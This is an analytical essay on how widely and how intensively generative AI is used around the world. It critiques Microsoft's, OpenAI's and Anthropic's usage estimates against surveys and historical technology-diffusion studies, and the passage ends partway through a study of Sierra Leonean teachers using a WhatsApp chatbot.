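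Microsoft also wrote in January that roughly one in six people worldwide used generative AI, but that was the share of people aged 15 to 64, who make up about 65% of the world's population. If nobody outside that age group used AI, the share of all people was closer to one in ten. On the same assumption, the 18.8% for mid-2026 is about 1 billion people, or 12% of the world's population.

### From Windows computers to whole countries

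Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain how Microsoft makes these estimates. The company starts with Windows computers whose owners let it collect usage data, and works out what share of their users visited an AI service. It then multiplies this by an estimate of how many people in the country have a computer or tablet:

share who use AI on a computer = share of Windows users who use AI × share of people with a computer

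Next it estimates AI use on phones, which it can't measure directly, by assuming that the ratio of phone to computer use is the same for AI as for all web traffic in that country. Finally it adds the two shares and subtracts the share of people who probably use AI on both devices.

Suppose 40% of Windows users in a country visit an AI service and 25% of people have a computer. Then 10% of people use AI on a computer. If phones and computers carry equal web traffic, the estimate for phones is also 10%. Microsoft treats the two groups as independent, so it estimates that 1% of people (10% × 10%) are in both and that 19% use AI on at least one device. But people who use AI on a computer are more likely than others to use it on their phone, as Misra and colleagues acknowledge. If half of the phone users also used AI on a computer, the overlap would be 5% and the true figure would be 15%.

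The assumption about phones matters most in poor countries, where most of the traffic comes from phones. It could also be wrong in the other direction, because someone who talks to Meta's chatbot inside WhatsApp may never visit an AI website.

Microsoft counts anyone who visits one of 19 services even once as a user of generative AI, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). Microsoft also leaves out people who use a computer for less than 90 minutes a month, which raises the measured share.

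Microsoft uses averages where it has little data. If unusually few people in a country share their data, it mixes that country's rate of AI use with the world's, giving the two equal weight when the rate of sharing is half the average. This lowers high rates of use and raises low ones. Many African countries are given the average for their region, so Burundi, Ethiopia and Tanzania all have the same figure.

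The data are also weak in Russia, Iran and China. Misra and colleagues estimated that China had a little over 195 million users in mid-2025, but CNNIC, which publishes the country's official internet statistics, counted 515 million in June of that year. The 19 services don't include Doubao, one of the most popular Chinese chatbots. Using the official count would raise Microsoft's world figure for that period from 15% to about 21%, a bigger change than all the growth Microsoft has reported since.

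### What surveys find

The best official survey comes from the European Union. In 2025, national statistical offices asked around 330,000 people aged 16 to 74 whether they had used a generative AI tool to create text, pictures, code or video in the previous three months, according to Our World in Data's *Share of people in European countries using generative AI tools* (2026). The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* reports that 32.7% had. About 25% had used one for personal purposes, 15% for work and 9% for formal education.

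The table sets the survey beside Microsoft's estimates for the first half of 2025 in four countries.

| Country | Microsoft, ages 15–64 | Survey, ages 16–74 |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 26.6% | 48.4% |
| Italy | 25.8% | 19.9% |
| Bulgaria | 25.4% | 22.5% |
| Romania | 15.3% | 17.8% |

Denmark had the highest use of any EU country in the survey, and Italy and Bulgaria were among the three lowest, but Microsoft's rates for Denmark, Italy and Bulgaria are within about a percentage point of each other. This is harder to explain because the survey, unlike Microsoft's figures, includes people aged 65 to 74, who use AI less. One possible cause is that few Danes share their data, which would have led Microsoft to adjust Denmark's rate towards the world average. Surveys have errors too, because people forget or don't realise that a tool uses AI, but a survey of this size is unlikely to be wrong about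 whether Danes use AI more than Italians. Microsoft's rankings of individual countries, including the United States' 21st place, therefore need a good deal of caution.

American surveys also find much higher use than Microsoft does. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2024, and about 55% a year later. Microsoft's figure for the United States was 26.3% in the first half of 2025. The economists recruited people online, which probably brought in too many who are comfortable with new technology, so the true share may be between the two estimates. If 55% were right, use would be higher in the United States than in any EU member state.

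### Comparing AI with the personal computer and the internet

Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* calls AI "the fastest-spreading technology in human history" and says more than 1.2 billion people have used it in under three years. Microsoft sells AI and benefits if people think everyone else is already using it. Its estimate for the first half of 2025 implies only about 800 million users. Both numbers can be right if a third of the people who had tried AI were no longer using it.

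Bick, Blandin and Deming, who don't sell AI, made a more careful comparison for the United States. They measured adoption from the first mass-market version of each technology: the IBM PC in 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in 1995 and ChatGPT in November 2022. About three years later, 20% of Americans used a personal computer, 30% used the internet and 55% used generative AI. AI's lead was smaller at work, where they found in 2024 that it had spread only about as fast as the PC.

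The result depends on the starting dates. The next table uses the same 55% for AI but varies those dates. The internet figures come from ITU's annual series.

| AI counted from | Internet counted from | Years | AI | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Commercial opening, 1995 | 3 | 55% | 30% |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Commercial opening, 1995 | 5 | 55% | 43% |
| Transformer, 2017 | Commercial opening, 1995 | 8 | 55% | 62% |
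| Transformer, 2017 | First dial-up sales, 1989 | 8 | 55% | 22% |

GPT-3 was the first OpenAI language model that outside developers could pay to use, and the transformer is the design nearly all such models use. The internet's adoption looks faster than AI's only in the third row, which counts AI from a research paper but the internet from its mass-market launch. When the count starts at a similar stage for each technology, AI is clearly faster than both the internet and the PC. The PC looks even slower if its count starts in 1975 with the Altair, a computer sold as a kit.

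The comparison depends as much on the measure of AI use as on the choice of year. According to Microsoft, 33% of working-age Americans used AI three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. At the same point after 1995, between 30% and 36% of Americans used the internet, so adoption of the two is about level by this measure. The internet figures, from the ITU, include children, who used the early internet less than adults, so the share among working-age people was probably a little higher.

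Worldwide, AI use spread much faster than internet use at first, but has since grown at about the same pace. By Microsoft's estimate, AI reached about 12% of all people in mid-2026, less than four years after ChatGPT's release. Internet use reached 12% in about 2003, some 14 years after the first companies sold dial-up access, and then grew by about 2 percentage points a year. AI use has grown by 3.7 points among people aged 15 to 64 in a little over a year, or about 2 points of the whole population per year. If Microsoft is missing much of the growth in China, the true pace is higher.

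### A fast start on other people's networks

An American who wanted a mobile phone in 1983 had to pay almost $4,000 and live near one of the first masts. When ChatGPT came out in 2022, anyone with a device that was already online could use the basic version for free. Misra and colleagues report that ChatGPT passed 1 million users in five days and reached 400 million by February 2025.

The chain of steps explains the difference. For the internet to spread, operators had to build networks and people had to buy devices, so coverage, ownership and internet use all started near zero. When ChatGPT appeared, about two-thirds of the world's people were already online, so only the share of them who used AI had to rise, and that share can rise quickly.

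DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a free chatbot in January 2025, and Microsoft estimates that the share of working-age Chinese people using AI rose from 8% to 20% within months. Chinese internet use took more than two years to rise by a similar amount in the 2000s. The rise in AI use was partly because DeepSeek was available in China, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT. Microsoft also finds heavy use of DeepSeek in Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, and growing use in Africa, where partnerships with firms such as Huawei have helped it spread. The data for several of these countries are poor, but a jump this large in China is unlikely to be an error.

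The same chain limits how many people can use AI. People who are offline can't use a chatbot unless someone else uses it for them or they can reach one by an ordinary phone call. ITU estimates that 32% of people in low-income countries are online in 2026. If all of them used AI, the share of people using it there would still be slightly below the 33% that Microsoft reports for the United States today, though the share would be higher if only people of working age were counted. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) says that nearly 4 billion people lack the basics they would need to use AI. That is about twice the number who are offline, so the figure must include many people who are online but lack something else, such as digital skills.

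In some countries, AI use has already passed estimated ceilings that were lower than the limit set by internet access. Most rich countries had rates of AI use between 25% and 45% in the first half of 2025, and use rose less steeply with income among them than among poorer countries. Misra and colleagues saw this as a sign of "a potential ceiling to AI adoption given current conditions". Within about a year, the rate rose from 41.7% to 49.9% in Ireland and from 40.9% to 49.6% in France, and six countries were above 45%.

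### AI use among people who are online

In poor countries, AI use is much higher among internet users than among the working-age population as a whole. Misra and colleagues estimate that 12% of working-age people in Zambia used AI in the first half of 2025, but 34% of those who used the internet did. In Pakistan, the figures were 10% and 33%. In the 15 countries with the lowest internet use, out of 111 with enough data, AI use averaged 9% of working-age people but 23% of internet users, compared with 20% of internet users in the other countries. They conclude that the main barrier in these 15 countries is a lack of access, not a lack of demand.

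Much of the increase comes from dividing the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use AI by the share of people of all ages who use the internet. In a country with many children, internet use among people of working age is well above the average for everyone, so the denominator is too low.

Pakistan shows how much this matters. The calculation there is

9.65% who use AI ÷ 28.8% who use the internet = 33%

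Only about three in five Pakistanis are aged 15 to 64. If all the country's internet users were in that age group, 48% of the group would be online, and 20% of those online would use AI. Since some internet users are younger or older, the true share of the group's internet users who use AI should be between 20% and 33%. GSMA's surveys suggest it is close to 20% or lower. They found that 60% of men and 45% of women in Pakistan used mobile internet in 2024, which would make the share about 18%.

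The same correction makes little difference in countries where nearly everyone is online, because internet use among people of working age can't exceed 100%. In the 15 poorly connected countries, it could reduce the average from 23% to around 15%. People who are online there probably use AI somewhat less than those online elsewhere.

A second feature of the method also raises the figures for poor countries. Microsoft converts the number of computers per person to a scale on which the country with the fewest gets 0.1, to avoid what Misra and colleagues consider unrealistically low results. If the lowest country has 2 computers per 100 working-age people and a country near the top has 100, a country with 5 gets a score of about 0.13, as if 13% of its people had a computer. Some increase is reasonable, since several people may share a computer in an office or an internet café, but nobody has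 tested whether this is the right amount.

Regional averages cause even stranger results, though the 15-country comparison leaves them out. Burundi, for example, is assigned East Africa's average AI use rate of 6.4%. Dividing that by Burundi's very low internet use gives a connected rate of 55%, higher than Norway's 46%. Because the 6.4% is a regional average, this isn't evidence that Burundians who are online are keener on AI than Norwegians.

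Misra and colleagues cite Google searches for "ChatGPT" as independent support, because Pakistan, Nepal, Sri Lanka, Peru and Panama rank very high. Google reports these searches as a share of all searches in a country, so they confirm strong interest among people already online, but they can't show whether people offline would be equally interested.

In Chen's surveys, people who were online were younger, richer and better educated than people who were not. The same traits are associated with AI use in Europe. Students use AI most in all 25 EU countries that Euronews (2026) compared, the most educated people use it most in every country except Ireland, and people in the highest-income households use it most in 22.

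A hypothetical country shows how this could affect the conditional use rate as more people come online. Suppose 30% of people finished secondary school, 80% of them are online, and 40% of those online use AI. Of the other 70%, only 15% are online, and 10% of those online use AI.

| | Now | If everyone came online |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people online | 34.5% | 100% |
| Share of people using AI | 10.7% | 19% |
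| AI users as a share of people online | 31% | 19% |

Connecting everyone to the internet would nearly double AI use, but applying today's rate of 31% to the whole population would overestimate the result by 12 points. The rate could fall less than this if AI becomes easier to use by voice, or if new users learn from those around them. Microsoft's data may also overstate the 31%, because people with a Windows computer are more privileged than people with only a phone. Misra and colleagues warn that newly connected people may have fewer digital skills or worse connections, and recommend teaching skills as well as making internet access cheaper.

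### Why Europeans say they don't use AI

In 2025, 94% of people in the EU had used the internet in the previous three months, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. Dividing the 32.7% who used AI by this figure gives a conditional use rate of about 35%. Almost two-thirds of internet users therefore had not used AI, and very few of them could have lacked a device or a signal.

The survey asked people who don't use AI why they don't. The possible answers included having no need for the tools, not knowing that they existed and not knowing how to use them, according to *Individuals* (2026) by EIGE, the EU's gender equality agency. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, reports that 64% said they had no need. The Dutch bank ING also found this to be the most common reason in the eurozone, in its *AI monthly*. If the 64% applies to everyone who is online but doesn't use AI, about 39%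 of people in the EU see no need for it, more than the share who use it.

Europeans who don't use AI are more likely to give lack of relevance as their main reason than people in poor countries who don't use the mobile internet. In this they resemble the Americans who were still offline in 2013. Some chatbots are free and most Europeans can read, so a lack of interest is one of the few obstacles left.

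Some people have less use for AI than others. Among users aged 16 to 24, 62% use it for school or university, and more than half of users in each of the main working-age groups use it for work. A retired person has neither coursework nor a job to use it for. If this is the main explanation, use will level off well below 94% unless the tools become useful for more everyday tasks.

"No need" can also mean that someone has never seen what the tool can do. Many of the South Koreans who first tried ChatGPT to make cartoon pictures would probably have said a month earlier that they didn't need it. The answers date from 2025, so they are reactions to older models.

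## How fully a technology is used once people have it

Microsoft's figures count someone who tried a chatbot once the same as someone who works with one all day. Counts of phone owners and internet users have the same limitation. Two countries can have the same share of users and still differ greatly in intensity of use, or how much those users do with the technology.

### Arriving late and using less

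Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, studied 25 technologies in 139 countries, from late eighteenth-century spinning machines to the internet. A country can fall behind because a technology arrives late or because people use little of it after it arrives. On a graph of use over time, a longer adoption lag moves the country's curve to the right, and a lower intensity of use moves it down.

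The table shows the difference with invented figures for computers per 100 people.

| Country | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 20 | 40 | 50 |
| Starts ten years late | 5 | 20 | 40 |
| Starts on time, half the intensity | 10 | 20 | 25 |

In 2000 the late starter and the low-intensity country are both behind the leader, with 20 computers per 100 people each, so no one could tell them apart from a survey that year. Over the next ten years, the late starter doubles its number of computers, while the low-intensity country and the leader each increase theirs by a quarter.

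Comin and Mestieri use this difference in shape. In simplified form, their curve is

log of use = a + g × t + b × ln(t − τ − D)

Here t is the year, τ is the year of invention, D is the adoption lag and a is the level, which they use to calculate intensity. The last term rises steeply just after a technology arrives and then flattens, so a curve that is still steep suggests a recent arrival. They estimate g and b mainly from the United States, Britain and France, which have the longest records, and assume both are the same in every country. They then find the values of D and a that best fit each country's data, after allowing for the effect of income on demand.

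The next table applies their trend lines to technologies invented in three different years. "Western" means 17 rich countries, including Japan.

| Year of invention | Lag, Western | Lag, other countries | Difference | Intensity in other countries, relative to Western |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 42 years | 55% |
| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 14 years | 37% |
| 1983 | 11 years | 14 years | 3 years | 24% |

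New technologies now reach poorer countries almost as soon as they reach rich ones, but the gap in how much people use them has grown.

Individual technologies can differ from these trend lines. Mobile phones, which the study dates to 1973, took an average of 14 years to reach a country, and their average intensity was 48% of the Western level. The internet, dated to 1983, took 6 years and had an average intensity of 47%. These averages include the Western countries. Across all 25 technologies, the average intensity is also 47%, or about 36% without the Western countries.

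Comin and Mestieri's "intensity" depends on how many people adopt a technology and how much each of them uses it. Their data on phones and the internet count phones and users, not calls or downloads, so low intensity in these two cases mostly means that a smaller share of people had a phone or went online.

### How much of the income gap this explains

In 1820, average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that in the rest of the world. By 2000, the ratio was 7.2. Comin and Mestieri put their estimated adoption lags and intensities of use into a model of economic growth to see how much of this widening they could reproduce. In the model, the income gap widened by a factor of 2.95, about 75% of the 3.9-fold widening in the historical data.

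In the model, long adoption lags account for about half of the widening in the income gap between rich and poor countries in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth century, shorter lags helped poorer countries catch up, but falling intensity of use more than offset this. Without that fall, relative incomes in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820.

The model assumes that using more technology makes a country richer, so it can't show which way the causation runs. Bad schools or weak institutions could keep a country poor and also limit how much technology people use. Comin and Mestieri don't explain why intensity of use diverged, and they found no sign that newer technologies need more capital. But the result does not depend heavily on how they adjust for income. When they let demand for technology rise faster than income, the model still produced 67% of the widening.

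### Why newer technologies seem to converge

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a working paper from the United Nations' World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), reports more encouraging results. It applies nearly the same method to 31 technologies, adding electric cars, solar power, wind power and the 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks. It reports that adoption lags fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000, and that intensity of use in developing economies averages 53% of the level in advanced ones.

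The 15 years and the 53% don't quite match the paper's detailed results. The only technologies in the study from after 2000 are 3G and 4G, which had average lags of 7 and 2 years. Fifteen years is closer to the average of about 17 for everything invented since 1950. The 53% is an average that includes the advanced economies, and without them it would be about 43%.

For technologies invented before 1990, Fink and colleagues find the same divergence as Comin and Mestieri. The newer the technology, the less intensively developing economies use it. The pattern reverses for technologies invented since 1990, but that group contains only 2G, 3G and 4G, and the study measures all three by how many people live within reach of a signal.

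| Technology | Year of invention | What the data count | Average lag | Average intensity, relative to advanced economies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computers | 1973 | Computers | 14 years | 50% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | Phones | 14 years | 43% |
| Internet | 1983 | Users | 6 years | 44% |
| 2G | 1991 | People covered | 8 years | 110% |
| 3G | 2001 | People covered | 7 years | 98% |
| 4G | 2009 | People covered | 2 years | 135% |

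The two studies therefore disagree much less than they seem to. Coverage has converged, but the WIPO paper finds that the intensity of use of phones and the internet is about as low as in the earlier paper. Fink and colleagues call the network results "compelling evidence of technological leapfrogging", but network coverage does not show that people in the area have phones. The 135% for 4G arises because the method adjusts for income and for how recently the network arrived. It can't mean that a larger share of people have a signal than in advanced economies, where nearly everyone has one.

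Coverage also can't exceed 100%, so once nearly everyone in rich countries has a signal, the gap with poorer countries can only narrow. It may open again with each new network. The study doesn't include 5G, which has barely reached low-income countries.

Both studies may also be out of date on phones and the internet. They rely on a historical dataset published in 2009, and Fink and colleagues do not appear to have extended its phone and internet figures. Data that stop in the 2000s miss much of the phone's spread in poor countries, such as its rapid growth in Nigeria between 2005 and 2010. For many countries, the data cover only the early part of the curve, where the final level is hardest to estimate. The method deals with this by assuming that the curve has the same shape everywhere. Comin and Mestieri could not reject that assumption for 94% of the country and technology pairs they tested,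 but short series rarely contain enough information to reject it.

More recent figures still show a wide gap in use, and it is wider for the internet than for phones. In 2026, phone ownership in low-income countries is about 60% of the level in high-income countries, and internet use is about 34%.

### Data traffic and online activities

Data traffic comes closer to measuring how much each user does. ITU reports that the average mobile broadband subscription uses 3.4 GB a month in low-income countries and 20 GB in high-income ones. At about 0.7 GB an hour, that is enough for roughly five hours of standard-quality video a month in low-income countries and almost 30 hours in high-income ones.

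The gap in mobile data traffic is much larger per person than per subscription, because a smaller share of people in low-income countries are online. If every internet user had exactly one mobile subscription, traffic would be 18.6 GB a month per person in high-income countries (93% × 20 GB) and 1.1 GB in low-income ones (32% × 3.4 GB). That would be a 17-fold difference per person, compared with a sixfold difference per subscription.

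Data use is a poor measure of benefit, however. A trader who checks prices by text message uses almost no data and may gain more from it than someone who watches films all evening. Low traffic is a sign of restricted use only if people would do more online with cheaper data. They probably would in Sub-Saharan Africa, where few people could afford 20 GB a month.

People who already have internet access also differ in their online skills and activities, which researchers call the "second-level digital divide". Daepp and Slaughter cite studies in which more educated people were more likely to look for information, read news and send email, while less educated people were more likely to spend their time on social media and entertainment. These studies suggest that the mix of activities differs, but not necessarily that less educated people do fewer kinds of things online. Because the studies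 compare people by education and social advantage, they provide little direct evidence about differences between rich and poor countries. Social media can also be useful, since many small businesses find customers there.

### The capability overhang

In *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), OpenAI argues that the same kind of gap is opening in AI. It defines a "capability overhang" as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. To measure this gap, OpenAI counted reasoning tokens, which a model generates while working on a problem before it answers. Models usually generate more of them for harder questions.

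Among people who pay for ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month in the United States, a "power user" at the 95th percentile uses seven times as much reasoning as the median user. Power users request almost three times as much reasoning per message, so they probably also send a little over twice as many messages.

Across more than 70 countries with many ChatGPT users, subscribers in the leading countries use three times as much reasoning as those in the lagging ones. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam have the highest averages, ahead of many richer countries. OpenAI suggests that connectivity, prices, language, education and the mix of industries could all contribute to the differences.

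Pakistan's high rank doesn't mean that Pakistanis in general use AI more fully than people in rich countries. Average income there is very roughly $130 a month, so a $20 subscription costs about 15% of it. Few people will pay that unless they have a demanding use for the tool, such as freelance programming. OpenAI acknowledges this bias.

Suppose that 100 people in every 1,000 subscribe in a rich country and each uses one unit of reasoning a day, while 5 in every 1,000 subscribe in a poor country and each uses three units. The rich country then uses almost seven times as much per resident, even though each of its subscribers uses only a third as much.

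OpenAI's figures for individual tasks include people who don't pay, which reduces the problem. Singapore, a rich country, leads in coding, with more than three times as many coding messages per user as a typical country. The differences are much smaller for easier uses, such as looking up information or making pictures, where the leading countries send only 46% more messages per user. Use of advanced tools, such as data analysis and coding agents, also varies widely, by a factor of two to four, but those figures again cover only Plus subscribers. Vietnam and Pakistan are among the leaders in using agents, which carry out tasks in several steps.

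### What reasoning tokens can and cannot measure

OpenAI defines the overhang as the gap between what the tools can do and how people use them, but its sevenfold figure compares some users with others. If a new model could do twice as much and nobody changed how they used it, the overhang would grow but the ratio would stay at seven. The ratio would also stay at seven if every user doubled their use, even though the overhang would shrink. OpenAI concedes that the measure doesn't capture the true limit of what the tools can do.

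A large ratio between the 95th percentile and the median is also normal for anything unevenly distributed. In the invented population used earlier to model handset purchases, the 95th percentile of income was 3.7 times the median. A ratio of seven is more unequal than that, but some people will always need a tool much more than others do.

A more basic objection is that reasoning tokens measure consumption, not benefit. Someone who only needs a letter translated gains nothing from ten minutes of reasoning. A vague question can use more tokens than a clear one, and a user who has to ask three times uses more tokens than someone who gets a good answer the first time. A company can also change how long its models reason by releasing a new version, even if users do nothing differently.

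Data from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, show only a loose link between an occupation's pay and the number of tokens used in conversations about its tasks. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) matched work conversations to the occupations that usually do such tasks. Marketing managers earn roughly twice as much as editors, and conversations about marketing managers' tasks used about 2.5 times as many tokens. But pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, and conversations about pharmacists' tasks used only about a twentieth as many tokens.

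Token use tends to rise with pay across occupations, so it gives some indication of the value of the work. But hourly pay is only a rough guide to what one conversation is worth, and the link could be even weaker within a single occupation.

OpenAI also cites a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, in which people who used more advanced features reported saving more time. Time saved comes closer to measuring benefit than usage does, but the workers estimated it themselves. People whose jobs suit AI may also both use more features and save more time, in which case teaching the features to everyone else would save less time than the survey suggests.

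Even among people who regularly use the version of ChatGPT that their employer pays for, 19% have never used data analysis and 14% have never used the reasoning function. Some may not know what these tools can do, and others may not need them. OpenAI has an interest in the first explanation, because it sells the tools and its report promotes its programme of partnerships with governments. Its case would be stronger if it trained a random half of a group of users and compared their results with those of the rest.

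### What early users did with a chatbot

Daepp and Slaughter studied what people used AI for rather than how much they used it. They sorted conversations from a 2024 sample of regular Copilot users into schooling, paid work, household tasks, personal care and leisure. To stop large countries from dominating the sample, they took at most 250 users from each of 227 countries and territories.

In two-thirds of countries, schooling was the main purpose for most of these users. The next table shows how the share of users with each main purpose correlated with GDP per head. A correlation of 1 would mean that countries ranked in the same order by that share as by GDP per head, and −1 that they ranked in reverse order.

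| Main purpose | Correlation with GDP per head |
|---|---|
| Schooling | −0.64 |
| Paid work | −0.38 |
| Personal care | 0.52 |
| Leisure | 0.69 |
| Household tasks | 0.76 |

Early AI users in poorer countries were more likely to use it for study or work, while those in richer countries were more likely to use it for entertainment. Earlier studies of the internet found the opposite pattern, with less advantaged users spending more of their time on entertainment.

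People who used the chatbot for schooling tended to use it mostly for that. Schooling made up most of the conversations of 58% of those who ever used the chatbot for it, compared with 31% for leisure. Use was therefore probably narrower in poorer countries, simply because a larger share of users there were students.

The labels are imperfect. An AI model assigned them, and when two researchers labelled a test set by hand, they agreed with each other on only 70% of conversations. But random labelling mistakes usually weaken correlations, so they are unlikely to have produced ones this strong.

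Daepp and Slaughter offer three explanations. Students everywhere may be among the first to take up AI, and poorer countries may be at an earlier stage. Workers in rich countries may have moved to paid chatbots, leaving mostly casual use on the free one. Or people in poorer countries may have different needs. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. They also don't show whether students were learning more or having the chatbot do their homework, and the benefit depends heavily on which.

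### Claude use by country

Anthropic compares countries with an index:

usage index = country's share of Claude use ÷ country's share of working-age population

Anthropic's usage index compares how much people in a country use Claude with what its working-age population would predict, so an index of 2 means twice the predicted use. In September 2025, Anthropic reported an index of 4.6 for Singapore, 2.9 for Canada, 0.36 for Indonesia, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. Use per working-age person was therefore 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria. The index combines the number of people who use Claude with how much each one uses it, so it can't show which accounts for the gap.

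India had 5.8% of all Claude use in November 2025, more than any country except the United States, according to Anthropic's brief on the country. But that is less than a third of what would be expected for its working-age population.

Use of Claude per person rises with a country's income, but less than proportionally. Anthropic found that countries with 1% higher GDP per head had about 0.7% higher use per person. At that rate, a country with ten times the GDP per head of another would use Claude about five times as much per person.

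Anthropic (2026) wrote in its January report that income is a good explanation for the uneven use across countries. *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026), a critical blog post, disputes this and argues that the data do not really support a newspaper headline saying that rich countries' greater use of AI risks deepening inequality. Income is not the whole explanation. Denmark, for example, is richer than Canada, but its index in November 2025 was only 2.1. A strong average relationship doesn't show that income causes the difference, because richer countries also have more programmers, more schooling and better connections.

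The gap between countries was stable between August and November 2025, but in its March report Anthropic (2026) found that it had widened slightly by February 2026. Anthropic added up every country's use per person and found that the top 20 countries' share of the total had risen from 45% to 48%. This calculation gives small and large countries equal weight, so 48% is not the top 20's share of all conversations. Within the United States, however, use became more even, and the top ten states' share fell from 40% to 38%.

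These figures cover one company's product. About a third of conversations in the Claude app are about computing or mathematics, so countries with many programmers will rank higher than they would for AI use in general. A change of three points over three months could also reflect a marketing campaign or a rival's new model.

As with Copilot, the share of Claude conversations about coursework is highest in the poorest countries, and the share for personal purposes is highest in rich ones. Anthropic says this is because the first users in any country tend to be students and technical workers with a specific need, while casual users come later.

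The mix of conversations has also changed in a way that fits this explanation. Between November 2025 and February 2026, as new users signed up, personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of the total and coursework fell from 19% to 12%, though school holidays explain part of the fall. If casual users do come later, the average user's work with AI may become simpler as more people adopt it, even if nobody gets worse at using it. A comparison of average users can then make a country where few people use AI, such as Pakistan in OpenAI's ranking, look more advanced than one where many do.

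People may also get better at using AI with practice. Anthropic found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was about 3 points when Anthropic compared the same kinds of task, and 4 points when it also adjusted for country, model and type of use. But Claude judged which conversations were successful, and people who found it useless had probably stopped using it before six months. Following the same people from their first day would show how much they learn. If people do improve with practice, countries that adopted AI early will have more experienced users for some time, even after other countries catch up in the share of people who use it.

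## Where the comparison between phones and AI holds and where it fails

Phones began as a luxury and reached most of the world within a few decades, so forecasters often expect late adopters of AI to catch up in the same way. AI shares only some of the features that let phones spread so widely. Some of the differences suggest that it will spread faster than phones did, and others that it will spread more slowly.

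### The price of an answer and the price of a phone

AI is getting cheaper much faster than phones did. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) finds that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another could do so for 0.04 cents. By comparison, the cheapest mainstream handset in Rwanda took about five years to fall from $70 to $20.

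Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall in price at 5- to 10-fold a year. It also cites one study that found yearly falls of between 10- and 1,000-fold, depending on the level of performance, and another that found a 24.5-fold fall on one mathematics test but only about a threefold fall on another. Roodman and Bye found that the fall slows with time, from a 75-fold yearly rate just after models first reach a given score to about fivefold two years later. AI companies may also be selling below cost, in which case prices could rise again when their investors want a profit.

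Even the highest of these rates would make little difference to someone who can't afford a phone. The table shows what a new user in a typical low- or middle-income country might pay each month, using GSMA's median prices for 2024 and a cost of 30 cents per thousand chatbot answers.

| Item | Monthly cost | If AI becomes 13 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Handset ($54 over three years) | $1.50 | $1.50 |
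| 1 GB of data | $3.70 | $3.70 |
| 100 chatbot answers | $0.03 | $0.002 |
| Total | $5.23 | $5.20 |

The 13-fold fall saves this user less than 3 cents a month. If the memory shortage raises the price of the phone to $78, the phone will cost 67 cents more a month.

Falling prices matter much more for demanding work. If the price of a fixed level of performance falls 13-fold a year, a task that costs $10 today would cost 77 cents next year and 6 cents the year after. But *The Price of Progress* also found that much of the progress on benchmarks needed models that cost more to run, so people who want the best results may not see their bills fall at all. Falling prices therefore seem likely to speed up the spread of AI among people who are already online, but to change almost nothing for those who are not.

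### Servers far away and no need for other users

Mobile operators had to build masts near every group of customers, whereas AI companies can serve most of the world from a few places. According to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025), high-income countries had 77% of the world's co-location data-centre capacity (space that companies rent in shared buildings) in June 2025, and low-income countries had less than 0.1%. If masts were that unevenly spread, almost nobody in a poor country could make a call. But a server in Europe can process a question from Freetown over networks that already exist. This suggests that AI can spread faster than mobile phones did, though it leaves poor countries dependent on foreign companies.

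AI also lacks most of the phone's network effect. A chatbot is about as useful to its first user as to its billionth, so early adoption can be quick, and probably quicker than it was for phones. But people who don't use AI gain no new reason to start when their friends do, apart from seeing what it can do, so later adoption will probably be slower.

### Asking a question and judging the answer

A person searching the web has to choose search words, read several pages, often in a foreign language, and decide which to believe. A chatbot accepts an ordinary question, by voice if necessary, and can translate or simplify its answer. Difficulty with reading, one of the most common reasons for staying offline in rural South Asia, would matter less to phone owners who had a good voice service in their own language.

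Judging the answer is the harder skill. A chatbot's wrong answers can read as fluently as its right ones, and people who ask because they don't know the subject will have trouble spotting the errors. On the web, they can at least see who published a page when deciding whether to trust it.

AI agents require more of their users than chatbots do. Forward Future's *Why don't people care about AI agents yet?* points out that anyone can open a chatbot and type, whereas someone who uses an agent must connect accounts, grant permissions, define the task and supervise the results. The skills required therefore suggest that simple uses of AI will spread faster than advanced ones.

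### Teachers in Sierra Leone

Leapfrogging means skipping a stage of technology, as many Africans did when they got a mobile phone without ever having had a landline. The best evidence that people could skip the web in the same way by using AI comes from *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (Björkegren, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a study of 469 teachers and head teachers in Sierra Leone. Only 34% of the country's secondary schools had electricity in 2020, and 8% had internet access.

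The teachers could send questions about education to a free chatbot that appeared as a contact in WhatsApp. The chatbot passed the questions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, with instructions to use short, simple language and to assume that classrooms had few resources. The teachers sent 40,350 messages over 17 months. In about 69% of conversations they wanted a fact or an explanation, which a search engine should be able to provide.

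In a survey of one group of these teachers, 91% used WhatsApp every day, but only 25% searched the web at least monthly for help with teaching. By comparison, 53% of teachers used the chatbot on at least one day in 30 on average.

Björkegren and colleagues then searched for a random sample of the questions on the Sierra Leonean version of Google, using a simulated cheap phone with a local internet address. They compared the top five results for each question with the chatbot's answers.

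| | Chatbot answer | Web search result |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 156 words | 3,311 words |
| Average data needed to load it | 0.8 KB | 2,499 KB |
| Cost per thousand, 2024 | $0.30 | $2.41 |
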